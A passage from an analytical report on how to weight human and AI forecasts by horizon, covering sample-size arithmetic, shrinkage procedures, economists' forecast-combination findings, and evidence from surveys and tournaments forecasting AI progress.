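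*Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (Ren and Wang, 2025) is the only study here that reports separate results for longer horizons. Unlike the other studies, it used the AI to combine experts' forecasts. These came from the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, which covers growth, inflation and unemployment in the euro area. Ren and Wang gave the language model Qwen the experts' forecasts and the true values for the past three quarters. They told it to favor experts with good records, correct for slow reactions and take account of recent trends. They then compared Qwen's single combined forecast with a plain average of the experts' forecasts. The table converts their regression results into differences in typical error.

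| Forecast | One year ahead | Two years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| All three indicators | 11% lower (significant) | 6% lower |
| GDP growth | 23% lower (significant) | 11% higher |
| Unemployment | 6% lower (significant) | 24% lower |
| Inflation | no clear difference | no clear difference |

None of the two-year differences is statistically significant. The results don't establish Ren and Wang's conclusion that the model helps more at shorter horizons because the experts' two-year forecasts are worse and give it less useful information. The gap between 11% and 6% could easily be due to chance, and the estimates favor the shorter horizon for growth but the longer one for unemployment. With another model, DeepSeek, the typical error was 8% lower at one year and 13% higher at two years, but neither result was significant at the 5% level.

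Leakage is a more serious problem. The survey began in 1999, and the prompt included the date being forecast. The model may have learned from its training data how fast the euro area grew in that year, and the study did not control for this. The prompt also included an instruction to adjust for trend, so the model's answer was not necessarily a weighted average of the experts' forecasts. The improvement at one year may therefore reflect the model's own forecast or leaked outcomes rather than better weights. Removing any one of the three instructions reduced the improvement to only 3% to 4%, which was no longer significant.

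## Setting weights by horizon when few answers are known

Those studies didn't measure weights by horizon, so anyone who wants such weights has to estimate them from resolved questions. Short-range tournaments and data series produce hundreds or thousands of answers a year. Questions about events five or ten years away have produced none for current AI systems, so the estimates are weakest at long horizons, where people also have the least other evidence about whether to trust human or AI forecasts.

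### How many answers a comparison needs

Suppose a person and an AI answer the same questions, and a researcher subtracts one Brier score from the other on each question. If both average about 0.1 and typically differ by 15 percentage points, these differences have a standard deviation of about 0.1. To detect an average difference of δ, the researcher needs this many independent questions:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ²

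Here s is the standard deviation. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. n is about 3,100 for a difference of 0.005, 780 for 0.01, and 200 for 0.02. The spring Metaculus round scored 99 shared questions, so at three rounds a year, collecting 3,100 would take more than ten years.

Testing whether the gap changes with horizon takes even more data because it requires comparing two uncertain averages. Detecting that the AI's lead is 0.005 larger at one horizon than at another takes about 6,300 questions at each horizon.

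Tiwari and colleagues used the same formula to calculate that they needed about 1,800 events to detect a difference of only 0.0025. They needed fewer because they compared a forecast with a slightly adjusted version of itself, so the differences varied little (standard deviation 0.038).

All these figures assume independent questions. If each question has m forecasts and their score differences have a correlation of ρ, the number of forecasts required is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With five forecasts per question and a correlation of 0.5, the requirement rises from 3,100 forecasts to 9,400. Long-range forecasts also overlap in time. Five-year forecasts from January and February share 59 of their 60 months, and a 20-year record contains only four five-year periods that don't overlap.

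Waiting for more answers doesn't fully solve the problem, because by the time a researcher has enough to set a system's weight, nobody will be using that system any more.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Economists have faced a milder version of this problem for decades. They often find that a plain average of forecasts does as well as one with carefully estimated weights, a pattern that Stock and Watson named the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004. According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), the schemes that did best in Stock and Watson's comparison often adapted little or not at all to past data.

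*Combining expert forecasts* (Genre, Kenny and colleagues, 2013) tested many ways of combining forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters. Few beat the plain average on growth and unemployment. More did on inflation, but after allowing for the number of methods they had tried, Genre and colleagues cautioned against assuming the gains would last.

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the pattern to error in estimating the weights. To estimate the size of this effect roughly, let B be the Brier score of the best combination and D the average squared gap between the two forecasts. A weight that is off by e raises the Brier score by e² × D. A weight estimated from n independent answers has a variance of about B/(nD), so estimating it adds about B/n to the score on average. Staying at 50% when the best weight is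 w adds (w − 0.5)² × D. The next table assumes that B is 0.1 and that the forecasts typically differ by 15 points.

| Best AI weight | Gain over equal weights | Answers before estimating is worthwhile | Answers to detect the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.0002 | 440 | 14,000 |
| 70% | 0.0009 | 110 | 3,500 |
| 80% | 0.0020 | 50 | 1,550 |

Estimating a weight can therefore be worthwhile long before anyone can show that it helps. But if the best weight is near 50%, even several hundred answers may be too few to improve on a plain average. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that two sets of weights on the same forecasts must be "surprisingly disparate" before their accuracy differs meaningfully, as the last column illustrates.

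Estimating correlations adds to the problem. Wang and colleagues describe large comparisons in which combinations that ignored the correlation between errors did better than those that tried to account for it, and Smith and Wallis also support ignoring it. A common shortcut gives each source a weight proportional to 1 divided by its average squared error, so Brier scores of 0.09 and 0.10 give weights of 53% and 47%. For two sources, this avoids the extreme weights that the Bates–Granger formula can produce when errors are highly correlated, but it also gives weight to a source that adds nothing.

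*The forecast combination puzzle* (2016) adds that estimated weights can make a combination biased even when every forecast in it is unbiased. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) points to another cause, changes in the economy that make old weights wrong.

US inflation forecasts show that the exact weight can matter little and that relative accuracy can change over time. In *Fed's forecasting edge ebbed prepandemic, persisted in downside inflation surprises*, Chudik and Martínez García compared forecasts for the next four quarters by Federal Reserve staff and by private forecasters. From 1980 to 2019, the staff's mean squared error was 1.63, the private forecasters' was 1.58, and the plain average's was 1.54. These figures imply that the best weight on the staff was about 40%, which would have lowered the error only to about 1.538. Estimating that weight would become worthwhile after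 roughly 600 independent forecasts, but the sample has only 318, and they overlap heavily. The staff did better early in the period, while the private forecasters were generally ahead from the early 2000s.

### What economists found at different horizons

In one of the most detailed comparisons of judgement and statistics, the best weight depended more on the type of quantity than on the horizon. Faust and Wright (2009), in *Comparing Greenbook and Reduced Form Forecasts using a Large Realtime Dataset*, compared 145 sets of Federal Reserve staff forecasts from 1980 to 2000 with ten statistical methods that used only data available at the time.

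On inflation, the staff's typical error was generally 10% to 40% smaller than that of the statistical methods. The staff usually remained more accurate even when the statistical methods started from the staff's forecasts for the next three quarters and had to predict only later quarters. On economic growth, the staff had a clear advantage only for the current quarter.

Faust and Wright then averaged the staff forecast with one of the best statistical forecasts. The best weight on the staff forecast was close to 100% for inflation and about 50% for growth beyond the current quarter. A single weight of 75% for all year-ahead forecasts would have been too low for inflation and too high for growth. Hubert (2014), in *Revisiting the Greenbook’s Relative Forecasting Performance*, also found no staff advantage on output, and an advantage on inflation that grew with the horizon.

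A different group of experts lost their advantage quickly. *Predicting Inflation* (Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir, 2010) compared the median forecast from a US survey of professional forecasters with two very simple rules. The table gives their average errors from 1995 to 2010, in percentage points.

| Inflation forecast for | Experts | Median of the last 20 quarters | Latest quarter's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
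| Current quarter | 0.89 | 1.45 | 1.81 |
| Next quarter | 1.44 | 1.46 | 2.06 |
| One year ahead | 1.49 | 1.48 | 2.03 |

The experts' judgement appears to help at every horizon when compared with the latest rate, but only in the current quarter when compared with the 20-quarter median. The choice of statistical forecast can therefore change how the best weight appears to depend on horizon, and so can the choice of AI system.

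Aiolfi, Capistrán and Timmermann (2010), in *Forecast Combinations*, compared survey and model forecasts of 14 US economic variables at one to four quarters ahead, a total of 56 comparisons. The average survey forecast beat every statistical model in 36 of them. At one quarter ahead, a single non-linear model was best for 8 of the 14 variables, so the survey was best for at most 6, which means it was best in at least 30 of the 42 comparisons at longer horizons. But when the data started in 1986 instead of 1981, the survey's total fell from 36 to 25. When they combined all the models and the survey, equal weights beat estimated weights in 38 of the 56 comparisons, although estimated weights did better on unemployment.

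These results don't support a general rule that judgement deserves more or less weight as the horizon lengthens. Circumstances matter too. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City concluded that adding judgement to a model's forecasts helps mainly in the near term during extraordinary events.

One simple method produces forecasts for each horizon without a separate estimate at each date. In *Forecasting Inflation*, Faust and Wright (2013) drew a smooth path from experts' estimate of current inflation to their long-run forecast, and it was about as accurate as the experts' own forecasts for the dates in between. Someone combining human and AI forecasts could likewise choose a short-range forecast and a long-run value carefully, then move gradually from one to the other.

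### A procedure for estimating the weights

The following procedure adapts the method of Tiwari and colleagues, who grouped questions by source rather than by horizon.

1. Begin with equal weights. Once enough questions have resolved, replace them with the overall weight that fits all the answers best.
2. Divide the questions into a few groups by horizon and type, and estimate the best weight in each.
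3. Move each group's weight from the overall weight toward its own estimate by a fraction n/(n + 50), where n is the number of resolved questions in the group.
4. Test the result in time order, using only answers that were available when each forecast was made.
5. Recalibrate the combined forecast on past combined forecasts.
6. Use the overall weight in any group where nothing has resolved.

Tiwari and colleagues waited for 150 resolved questions before changing the existing forecast, and for 150 past combined forecasts before recalibrating.

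In the third step, the shrinkage, the 50 acts like 50 imaginary answers that agree with the overall weight. A group with 50 real answers gets a weight halfway between the overall weight and its own estimate. With 1,000 answers, the group's estimate counts for 95%.

Under the same assumptions as the table of equal weights, the ideal constant is B/(D × T²), where T is how far the groups' true best weights typically lie from the overall weight. A constant of 50 is about right if T is 30 points. If T is only 10 points, the ideal constant is about 440, and using 50 would let small groups' weights move too far from the overall weight.

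Tiwari and colleagues tried constants from 10 to 200 while also varying another setting, and the best choice improved the Brier score by only 0.0001. But most of their questions came from sources with hundreds of answers, where the constant has little effect. With ten answers, a group's own estimate gets 50% of the weight if the constant is 10, 17% if it is 50 and 5% if it is 200.

Testing weights in time order is slow for long-range forecasts. A weight for a five-year forecast made in January 2027 can use only five-year forecasts made in January 2022 or earlier. Randomly splitting past questions into fitting and testing sets would let later events influence the weights on earlier forecasts. The test should also include equal weights and a single overall weight, to check whether separate weights for each group improve the forecasts.

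For recalibration, Tiwari and colleagues fitted a curve from past forecasts to how often the events happened, requiring that a higher forecast never get a lower corrected value. In their comparisons, this improved the Brier score by about 0.0007, while shrinkage improved it by about 0.0002. But a correction fitted to one-month questions may be wrong at ten years. When Tiwari and colleagues recalibrated the existing forecasts for comparison, they shrank each source's correction toward an overall correction, again by n/(n + 50). Shrinking each horizon's correction in the same way could work too.

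About 21% of their fitted weights were negative. A version without negative weights scored slightly worse, 0.0739 against 0.0732. Keeping every weight between 0 and 100% is still safer when very few answers are known, because negative weights are fragile. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which combinations without negative weights were at least as accurate and robust as the plain average.

### An example with ten long-range answers

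In a famous 2001 comparison based on 13 observations, Atkeson and Ohanian found that the Federal Reserve staff's inflation forecasts had about the same typical error as a simple no-change forecast, and concluded that the staff added nothing. When Faust and Wright closely reproduced the comparison, the staff's error was 96% of the simple forecast's. With the same definitions and their full sample, it was 73%. They calculated a 95% interval of 67% to 128% for the 13-observation figure, so the staff could have been much more or much less accurate than the simple forecast.

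Weights can be even less stable. Suppose 1,000 questions have resolved within three months, and the best AI weight on them is 40%. Another ten have resolved at two years, and on each of these people forecast a 30% chance and the AI forecast 50%. A single weight fitted to all the questions stays at about 40%, because nearly all of them are short-range. The table shows how the long-range weight depends on how many of the ten events happened.

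| Events that happened | Weight from the ten alone | Weight after shrinkage | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −50% | 25% | 35% |
| 3 | 0% | 33% | 37% |
| 4 | 50% | 42% | 38% |
| 5 | 100% | 50% | 40% |

Before shrinkage, each additional event raises the AI's weight by 50 percentage points. If the true chance of each event is 40%, the best weight is 50%, but there is a 38% chance that three or fewer events happen, which would give the AI a weight of zero or less based on the ten answers alone. Shrinkage cuts the effect of each event to about 8 points and keeps the combined forecast between 35% and 40% in all four cases. If the ten questions are really about three separate developments, n should be 3, and the group's own estimate should count for only 6%.

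Shrinkage has a weakness here because the "overall" weight comes almost entirely from short-range questions. If AI forecasters are good at one month and poor at two years, the procedure will keep giving them too much weight at two years until many more long-range questions resolve. Someone with a specific reason to expect this reversal, such as the runaway growth forecasts in the simulations, can shrink toward a different starting weight. They need to choose that weight before looking at the ten answers, because choosing it afterward can bring back the noise that shrinkage removes.

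### Separate groups or a smooth curve

Dividing horizons into groups creates artificial jumps in the weights. If one group ends at 90 days, questions with 89 and 91 days left can get quite different weights. Dividing by question type as well turns four horizon groups and three types into 12 groups, some of which will be nearly empty. Adding separate corrections for horizon and type to an overall weight requires only six estimates in total. But this assumes that horizon has the same effect on every type, which was not true of the inflation and growth forecasts.

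A curve avoids the jumps. In their more flexible methods, Tiwari and colleagues measured horizon as log(1 + T), where T is the number of days. On this scale, the step from one month to one year is about as large as the step from one year to ten. A straight line on that scale has only two numbers to estimate, and every resolved question helps estimate them.

Extending the line to horizons where no questions have resolved is risky. Suppose the AI's best weight is 50% at one week and 40% at six months, and no ten-year question has resolved. The line then gives a weight of 30% at ten years. If the six-month estimate is 35% instead, the ten-year weight is 21%, and if it is 45%, the ten-year weight is 40%. A 5-point error at six months becomes an error of about 10 points at ten years, even if a straight line is the right shape.

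A reasonable compromise is to use the curve only across horizons with many known answers, and beyond them either hold the weight constant or move it gradually back toward 50%. With very little data, two or three broad groups of horizons are easier to check than a curve and probably no less accurate.

### Discounting old models

Economists often favor recent results, either by using only a window of the latest observations or by giving older results less weight. Wang and colleagues warn that very short windows make the weights noisy. Aiolfi and colleagues describe the gains from changing weights over time as "elusive".

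The case for discounting is stronger with AI because the forecasters change so fast. On Metaculus, the best bots went from about 20 points behind the Pros to about one point behind in less than a year. Suppose each answer counts half as much for every year since the forecast. A three-year forecast is at least three years old when its answer arrives, so it counts for an eighth at most. Ten such answers count as at most 1.25, and with the constant of 50, the group's own estimate gets only about 2% of the influence, which leaves the weight almost exactly where the overall record puts it.

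*Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) uses a method called Fixed Share, which could suit fast-changing sources, and keeps separate weights for forecasts 1, 6 and 24 months ahead. Fixed Share lowers a source's weight after large errors, then redistributes a small share of the total weight (2% in this case) among the sources. This prevents any source's weight from staying at zero, so a source that was once poor can regain weight quickly if it improves.

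Discounting an old model's record doesn't justify assuming that the new model is better at every horizon, since more capable models in the growth simulations did better at short range and worse at long range. Running the old and new models side by side on current questions shows how much short-range accuracy has changed, and the overall weight can reflect that. Running the new model on old long-range questions wouldn't reliably show whether it is better at long range, because it may have learned the answers in training.

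### When to widen the range instead

Sometimes both sources are too confident, and changing their weights won't fix it. If a person expects a figure between 100 and 150, a model expects between 120 and 170, and the outcome is 300, moving weight from one to the other barely helps. Past misses can show what to change. If outcomes are usually closer to one source's forecasts, that source should get more weight. If they fall outside both ranges, sometimes above and sometimes below, the combined range should be wider. If they nearly always fall on the same side, the forecasts should be shifted toward that side to correct the bias.

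Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir found that the spread of the experts' individual inflation forecasts understated the uncertainty. Replacing it with a wider spread, calculated from the survey's errors over the previous 40 quarters, left the median unchanged but improved the CRPS one year ahead from 1.27 to 1.13, about 11%. For the current quarter it made no real difference (0.69 and 0.70). Methods that also adjusted the centre of the forecast didn't reliably reduce its average error.

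Ten long-range answers are too few to set a weight, but they can show that a forecaster's ranges are far too narrow. If a forecaster gives well-calibrated 80% ranges for ten independent questions, about two outcomes should fall outside them. The chance that five or more do is only about 3%. Old records also remain useful for checking ranges, because past outcomes show how much a quantity can move in five years, whichever model made the forecasts.

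A forecaster can widen a range by multiplying the distance from its median to each end by the same factor. When few answers are known, the forecaster can set that factor closer to its value at shorter horizons. For a fast-growing quantity, the top of the range is worth checking first, since a model's upper values may already be implausibly high. On yes-or-no questions, the equivalent is to move the combined probability toward the historical frequency. If people and the AI both give 90% to long-range events that happen 70% of the time, every weighted average of the two is 90%, so only this kind of correction lowers the forecast.

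## What this means for forecasts of AI progress

People made the longest-range forecasts of AI progress scored so far. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about threats to humanity, and 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have now resolved. The table shows the probability each group gave to the outcome that occurred on four AI questions, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. MATH is a test of competition mathematics, MMLU a set of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY a test of reading comprehension.

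| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On Metaculus's head-to-head scale, these probabilities put the experts about 104 points ahead, while the Pros' largest lead over the bots was 20. But the rapid improvement of language models probably drove all four outcomes, so they are much weaker evidence than four independent questions would be. The institute also highlighted them as surprises, and any group of forecasters looks worse when judged on the outcomes that surprised it most.

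The experts' lead on AI may partly reflect general optimism about technology. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The tournament therefore gives some reason to prefer experts on AI, but a weaker one than the table suggests.

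Individuals in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Taking the group's median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but not enough to show an advantage over the trend rule. Both rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, so the rules may do worse at forecasting AI progress.

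### Errors in both directions

People don't always underestimate AI. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The starting scores below include OpenAI's o3 model, although the survey didn't list o3's results for the first few weeks.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
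| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

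On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast missed by an average of 10 points. It was too high on SWE-bench, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and almost exactly right on FrontierMath. Some forecasters expected SWE-bench scores to keep climbing quickly until they levelled off near 90%. Some thought companies would avoid reporting high Cybench scores because these might suggest their models were dangerous.

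The errors were larger on revenue and public opinion. Revenue was nearly twice the forecast, and public concern rose by about a ninth of the expected amount. The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, so these forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as always forecasting 50%.

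Benchmarks may be easier to forecast because new scores appear often and can't pass 100%. Revenue has no such limit, and it grew about 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents had extrapolated two- or threefold growth. Public concern and risk ratings depend on how people and companies react to AI as well as on what it can do. A good record of forecasting benchmarks therefore doesn't justify the same confidence in forecasts of AI's effects.

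The direction of the error also depends on who makes the forecast. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted very fast progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on its numerical measures ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. The result depends on how they average, since counting each prediction equally, instead of each category, gave a mean of 75% even before the revision. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench score would reach 85% by mid-2025, but it was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, slightly beat the scenario's prediction, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

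People have recently underestimated AI's progress at forecasting too. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten reported that Metaculus users gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning that summer's Metaculus Cup, which an AI system then won. AI reached parity on ForecastBench about ten months earlier than the central projection, though within its 95% interval. Neither result proves the forecasters were poorly calibrated, since events given a 15% chance should sometimes happen.

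### Long-range forecasts that are still open

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and others about the future of AI. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*. A reader commented that this was only five problems out of 15, so the 95% interval for the model's underlying ability runs from about 15% to 58%. The forecasts were for the highest score, so a lucky result still counts.

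In its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the panel forecast the 80% time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. This is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes successfully 80% of the time. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and superforecasters 3.5, but before the survey closed, a new model had reached 3.1 hours.

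The experts' median forecasts imply that progress will slow sharply after 2026. Under their forecast for 2026, the horizon grows from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December, doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the experts' median date is 2030. The superforecasters' median date of 2028 is closer to a continued trend. A slowdown is possible, but it would help to know the experts' reasons before using their date.

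The typical expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed before 2100. AGI here means a commercially available AI that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all non-physical work at no more than five times the cost. If the panel does agree, the median expert expects AGI in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047. Multiplying the experts' conditional chances by 80% gives about a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, so their overall forecast is later than the 2050 median suggests.

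The panel's expectations of AI's impact by 2040 are rising slowly. Forecasters rated the impact on a ten-level scale, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture level 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 over nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between the groups.

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts much faster. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) reported little further change and somewhat more confidence. But *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless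 companies or governments deliberately slow progress. It also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence was METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. They infer that AI alone has sped up progress 1.7 times. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. But METR's range for the total speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times. If AI accounts for the same proportion of the acceleration throughout that range, its contribution could be about 1.2 to 2.4 times. The group's extrapolations for the arrival of the AI researcher range from February 2027 to mid-2028.

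Some of the gap between the panel and the AI Futures Project comes from different definitions, different survey dates, and the project's assumption of no deliberate slowdown. These differences can't explain most of it, because AI that beats top experts at virtually everything would probably meet the panel's standard for performance, though it might not meet the standard for cost. Neither group's recent shift shows that its new position is more accurate, because the forecasts haven't resolved yet.

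### AI forecasters on AI questions

Metaculus's bot tournament includes questions about AI, but Pros and bots answer too few of the same questions on each subject for a separate AI score to mean much. Some of the AI questions are also more about the industry than the technology, such as whether the US government would still designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk on May 1, 2026. The near-tie between Pros and bots is still relevant to short-range AI questions, since nothing suggests that bots do unusually badly on them.

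The broadest test of models' ability to foresee research advances has more discouraging results, although its design exaggerates how poorly they forecast. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used questions built from 4,760 scientific advances. Six models did no better than chance at judging whether an advance would happen. But many of the questions were altered versions of real findings, and GPT-5.4 also scored about 50% on findings from before its training cutoff. The test therefore seems to measure how well models tell true research claims from plausible false ones as much as how well they forecast.

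The models also predicted dates that were too late, with a median error of 6.5 months for GPT-5.4. But Wu and colleagues included only advances that had appeared by March 2026, and GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025. Its predictions for advances between those dates could be too early by at most about seven months but too late by any amount, so even a good forecaster's dates would tend to look late.

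A question about OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the computer-use benchmark, avoids this bias because it was still open. The top score in April 2026 was 79.6%, and the models had to predict when it would reach 83%. It did so in May, earlier than every model predicted. If scores on the two versions are comparable, extending a straight line from the survey's 72.6% at the end of 2025 through the April score would have given a date of about June, only slightly late.

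When people and GPT-4o had the same background material on 100 AI advances, people answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. People also predicted dates more accurately. The comparison favors people because they answered after many of the events had happened, and the only safeguard was their promise to skip any they recognised. GPT-4o is also far weaker than current systems.

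Newer models can predict the results of experiments to some extent. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models how much 269 proposed changes would raise or lower the scores of machine-learning programs. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the right direction 82% of the time. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the outcomes (R² = 0.49). More reasoning helped the three strongest models.

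Opus 5.5's predicted changes were somewhat too large. Scores changed by about 0.8 units on average for each unit it predicted, which is the R² of 0.49 divided by 0.61, the slope of the line fitted to predicted against actual changes. The figure for the other four models is 0.6 to 0.7. Bansal and colleagues conclude instead that every model underestimates large changes, and when a score changed by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 did typically predict a change of only about 1.2. But this happens to any imperfect forecaster, because extreme results usually involve some luck that nobody could predict.

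Predicting benchmark scores without knowing earlier results is harder. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 predicted scores from descriptions of 2025 tests and was off by an average of 14.8 percentage points. It was better at ordering the results than at predicting their size. A forecaster tracking a public leaderboard has much more information, so their error on a well-known benchmark over three months will probably be smaller.

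None of this evidence covers forecasts of AI capabilities years ahead. In an Astral Codex Ten essay, two AI systems gave probabilities of 1% and 2.2% for a US–China treaty to slow AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centers. The essay's author, who supports such a treaty, doubted these estimates because AI forecasters have little track record on such unusual questions. That doubt is fair, but it also applies to human forecasters, and agreement between two similar systems does little to remove it.

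### What carries over from other subjects

In the simulations, more capable models made the worst long-range forecasts when growth was fast and the trend could break, and both conditions apply to AI progress. Reasonable assumptions about METR's time horizon can give very different forecasts. If the horizon starts at 3.1 hours and doubles every seven months, it reaches about 1,200 hours after five years. If it doubles every four months, it reaches about 100,000 hours, or 50 years of full-time work. If growth stops after one year, it ends up between 10 and 25 hours, depending on the doubling time.

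In the simulations, the breaks slowed or reversed growth, but AI progress could also speed up if AI takes over more of the research. Cutting the top of a model's forecast range would guard against extrapolating too far, but it could repeat the superforecasters' mistake of 2022. It is better to give separate probabilities to a slowdown, a continued trend and an acceleration, then ask people and AI to forecast the outcome under each. This also shows whether they disagree about the technology or about the chance of regulation and shortages of computing power.

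The direction of the largest errors depends on the form of the question. For a fast-growing quantity, they come from forecasts that are too high, but for dates they come from forecasts that are too late. If a capability arrives in 2031, a forecast made now can be at most five years too early, but it can be decades too late. A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, and the Brier penalty on a yes-or-no question is limited whether the forecast is too high or too low. Someone worried about runaway growth therefore has more reason to reduce a model's weight when forecasting revenue in 2031 than when forecasting whether a particular capability will exist by then.

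### Old data, shared sources and interested parties

An AI model's knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026), language models correctly ordered 77% to 80% of pairs of AI systems by benchmark performance, but did worse on newer systems. A simple regression on the systems' names lost about as much accuracy on them, so newer systems seem harder to rank for other reasons too.

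Search can supply the latest results, but they help only if the forecaster starts from them. People also make the mistake of starting from old figures. The 2025 survey gave a starting revenue of $4.7 billion, based partly on data from August 2024, but the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI calculates that tripling the newer figure would have given $19.2 billion, still well below the outcome of $30.4 billion, so the old figure explains only part of the error.

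AI models may also have learned people's mistakes. Spiro compared how far people and three models overestimated or underestimated the likelihood of events in five subject areas. Before ChatGPT's launch, the two patterns had a correlation of 0.87. Afterwards it was −0.28, whereas it would have risen if forecasters had started copying the models. With only five subjects, neither correlation is statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that the models learned human biases.

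An AI forecaster that searches for long-range predictions about AI is likely to find those of the expert panel and the AI Futures Project, and may largely repeat them. Panel members may also consult an AI before they answer. Combining the human and AI forecasts could then count the same information twice. Blocking those sources while the AI forecasts, and asking people for their forecasts first, would limit this.

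Companies that build AI have a stake in how fast people think it is improving, and they supply much of the evidence. Two of the extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues use the productivity gains that company staff report and Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research is automated. Companies also build the forecasting models. Bansal and colleagues found no sign that models favored their own research ideas, but they didn't test whether a model is biased about its developer's prospects. Critics of the companies have a stake too. For example, the AI Futures Project wants a pause or a substantial slowdown in frontier AI development.

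### A benchmark score three months away

Suppose the best score on a computer-use benchmark is 70%, and we want to forecast the best score in three months. If we combine forecasts from a strong AI system with search and a panel of skilled forecasters, the AI should get about 40% to 60% of the weight, with 50% as the starting point. A model without search should get perhaps 10% to 25%. These ranges are reasoned judgments, since nobody has measured the best weights on AI questions.

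The weight starts at 50% mainly because Pros and bots nearly tied in 2026. Bots had slightly better numeric scores in spring, but that lead is too uncertain to justify giving them more weight. People made fairly good benchmark forecasts a year ahead in the 2025 survey, so their view also deserves substantial weight. A model without search may not know the current score or which models have come out since its training ended.

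If people forecast a benchmark score of 76% and the AI forecasts 73%, raising the AI's weight from 40% to 60% lowers the combined forecast only from 74.8% to 74.2%. The release of one new model can matter far more. Including o3 raised the 2025 survey's starting score on SWE-bench from 55% to 71.7%. If there is an even chance that a release will lift the score to 82%, and the score will otherwise stay near 71%, the average of 76.5% is an unlikely outcome. People and the AI should therefore both give full probability distributions, including the probability that a new model will appear in time.

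A trend line is also worth including, since individuals in the 2022 tournament couldn't beat one and the models in the OSWorld test predicted slower progress than one did. It could get a quarter of the total weight, with people and the AI sharing the rest. Whatever the weights, the range should be wide on a very small benchmark. At a score of 70%, chance alone gives a standard error of about 12 points on 15 problems, compared with 2.4 points on 361.

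The AI's weight should rise to 60% or 70% if the human forecast is several weeks old and a major model has come out since. It should fall to 20% or less if the AI's reasoning starts from an outdated score or confuses two versions of the test. Once about 50 similar questions have resolved, their results would determine half of the weight under the shrinkage procedure.

### A capability date five years away

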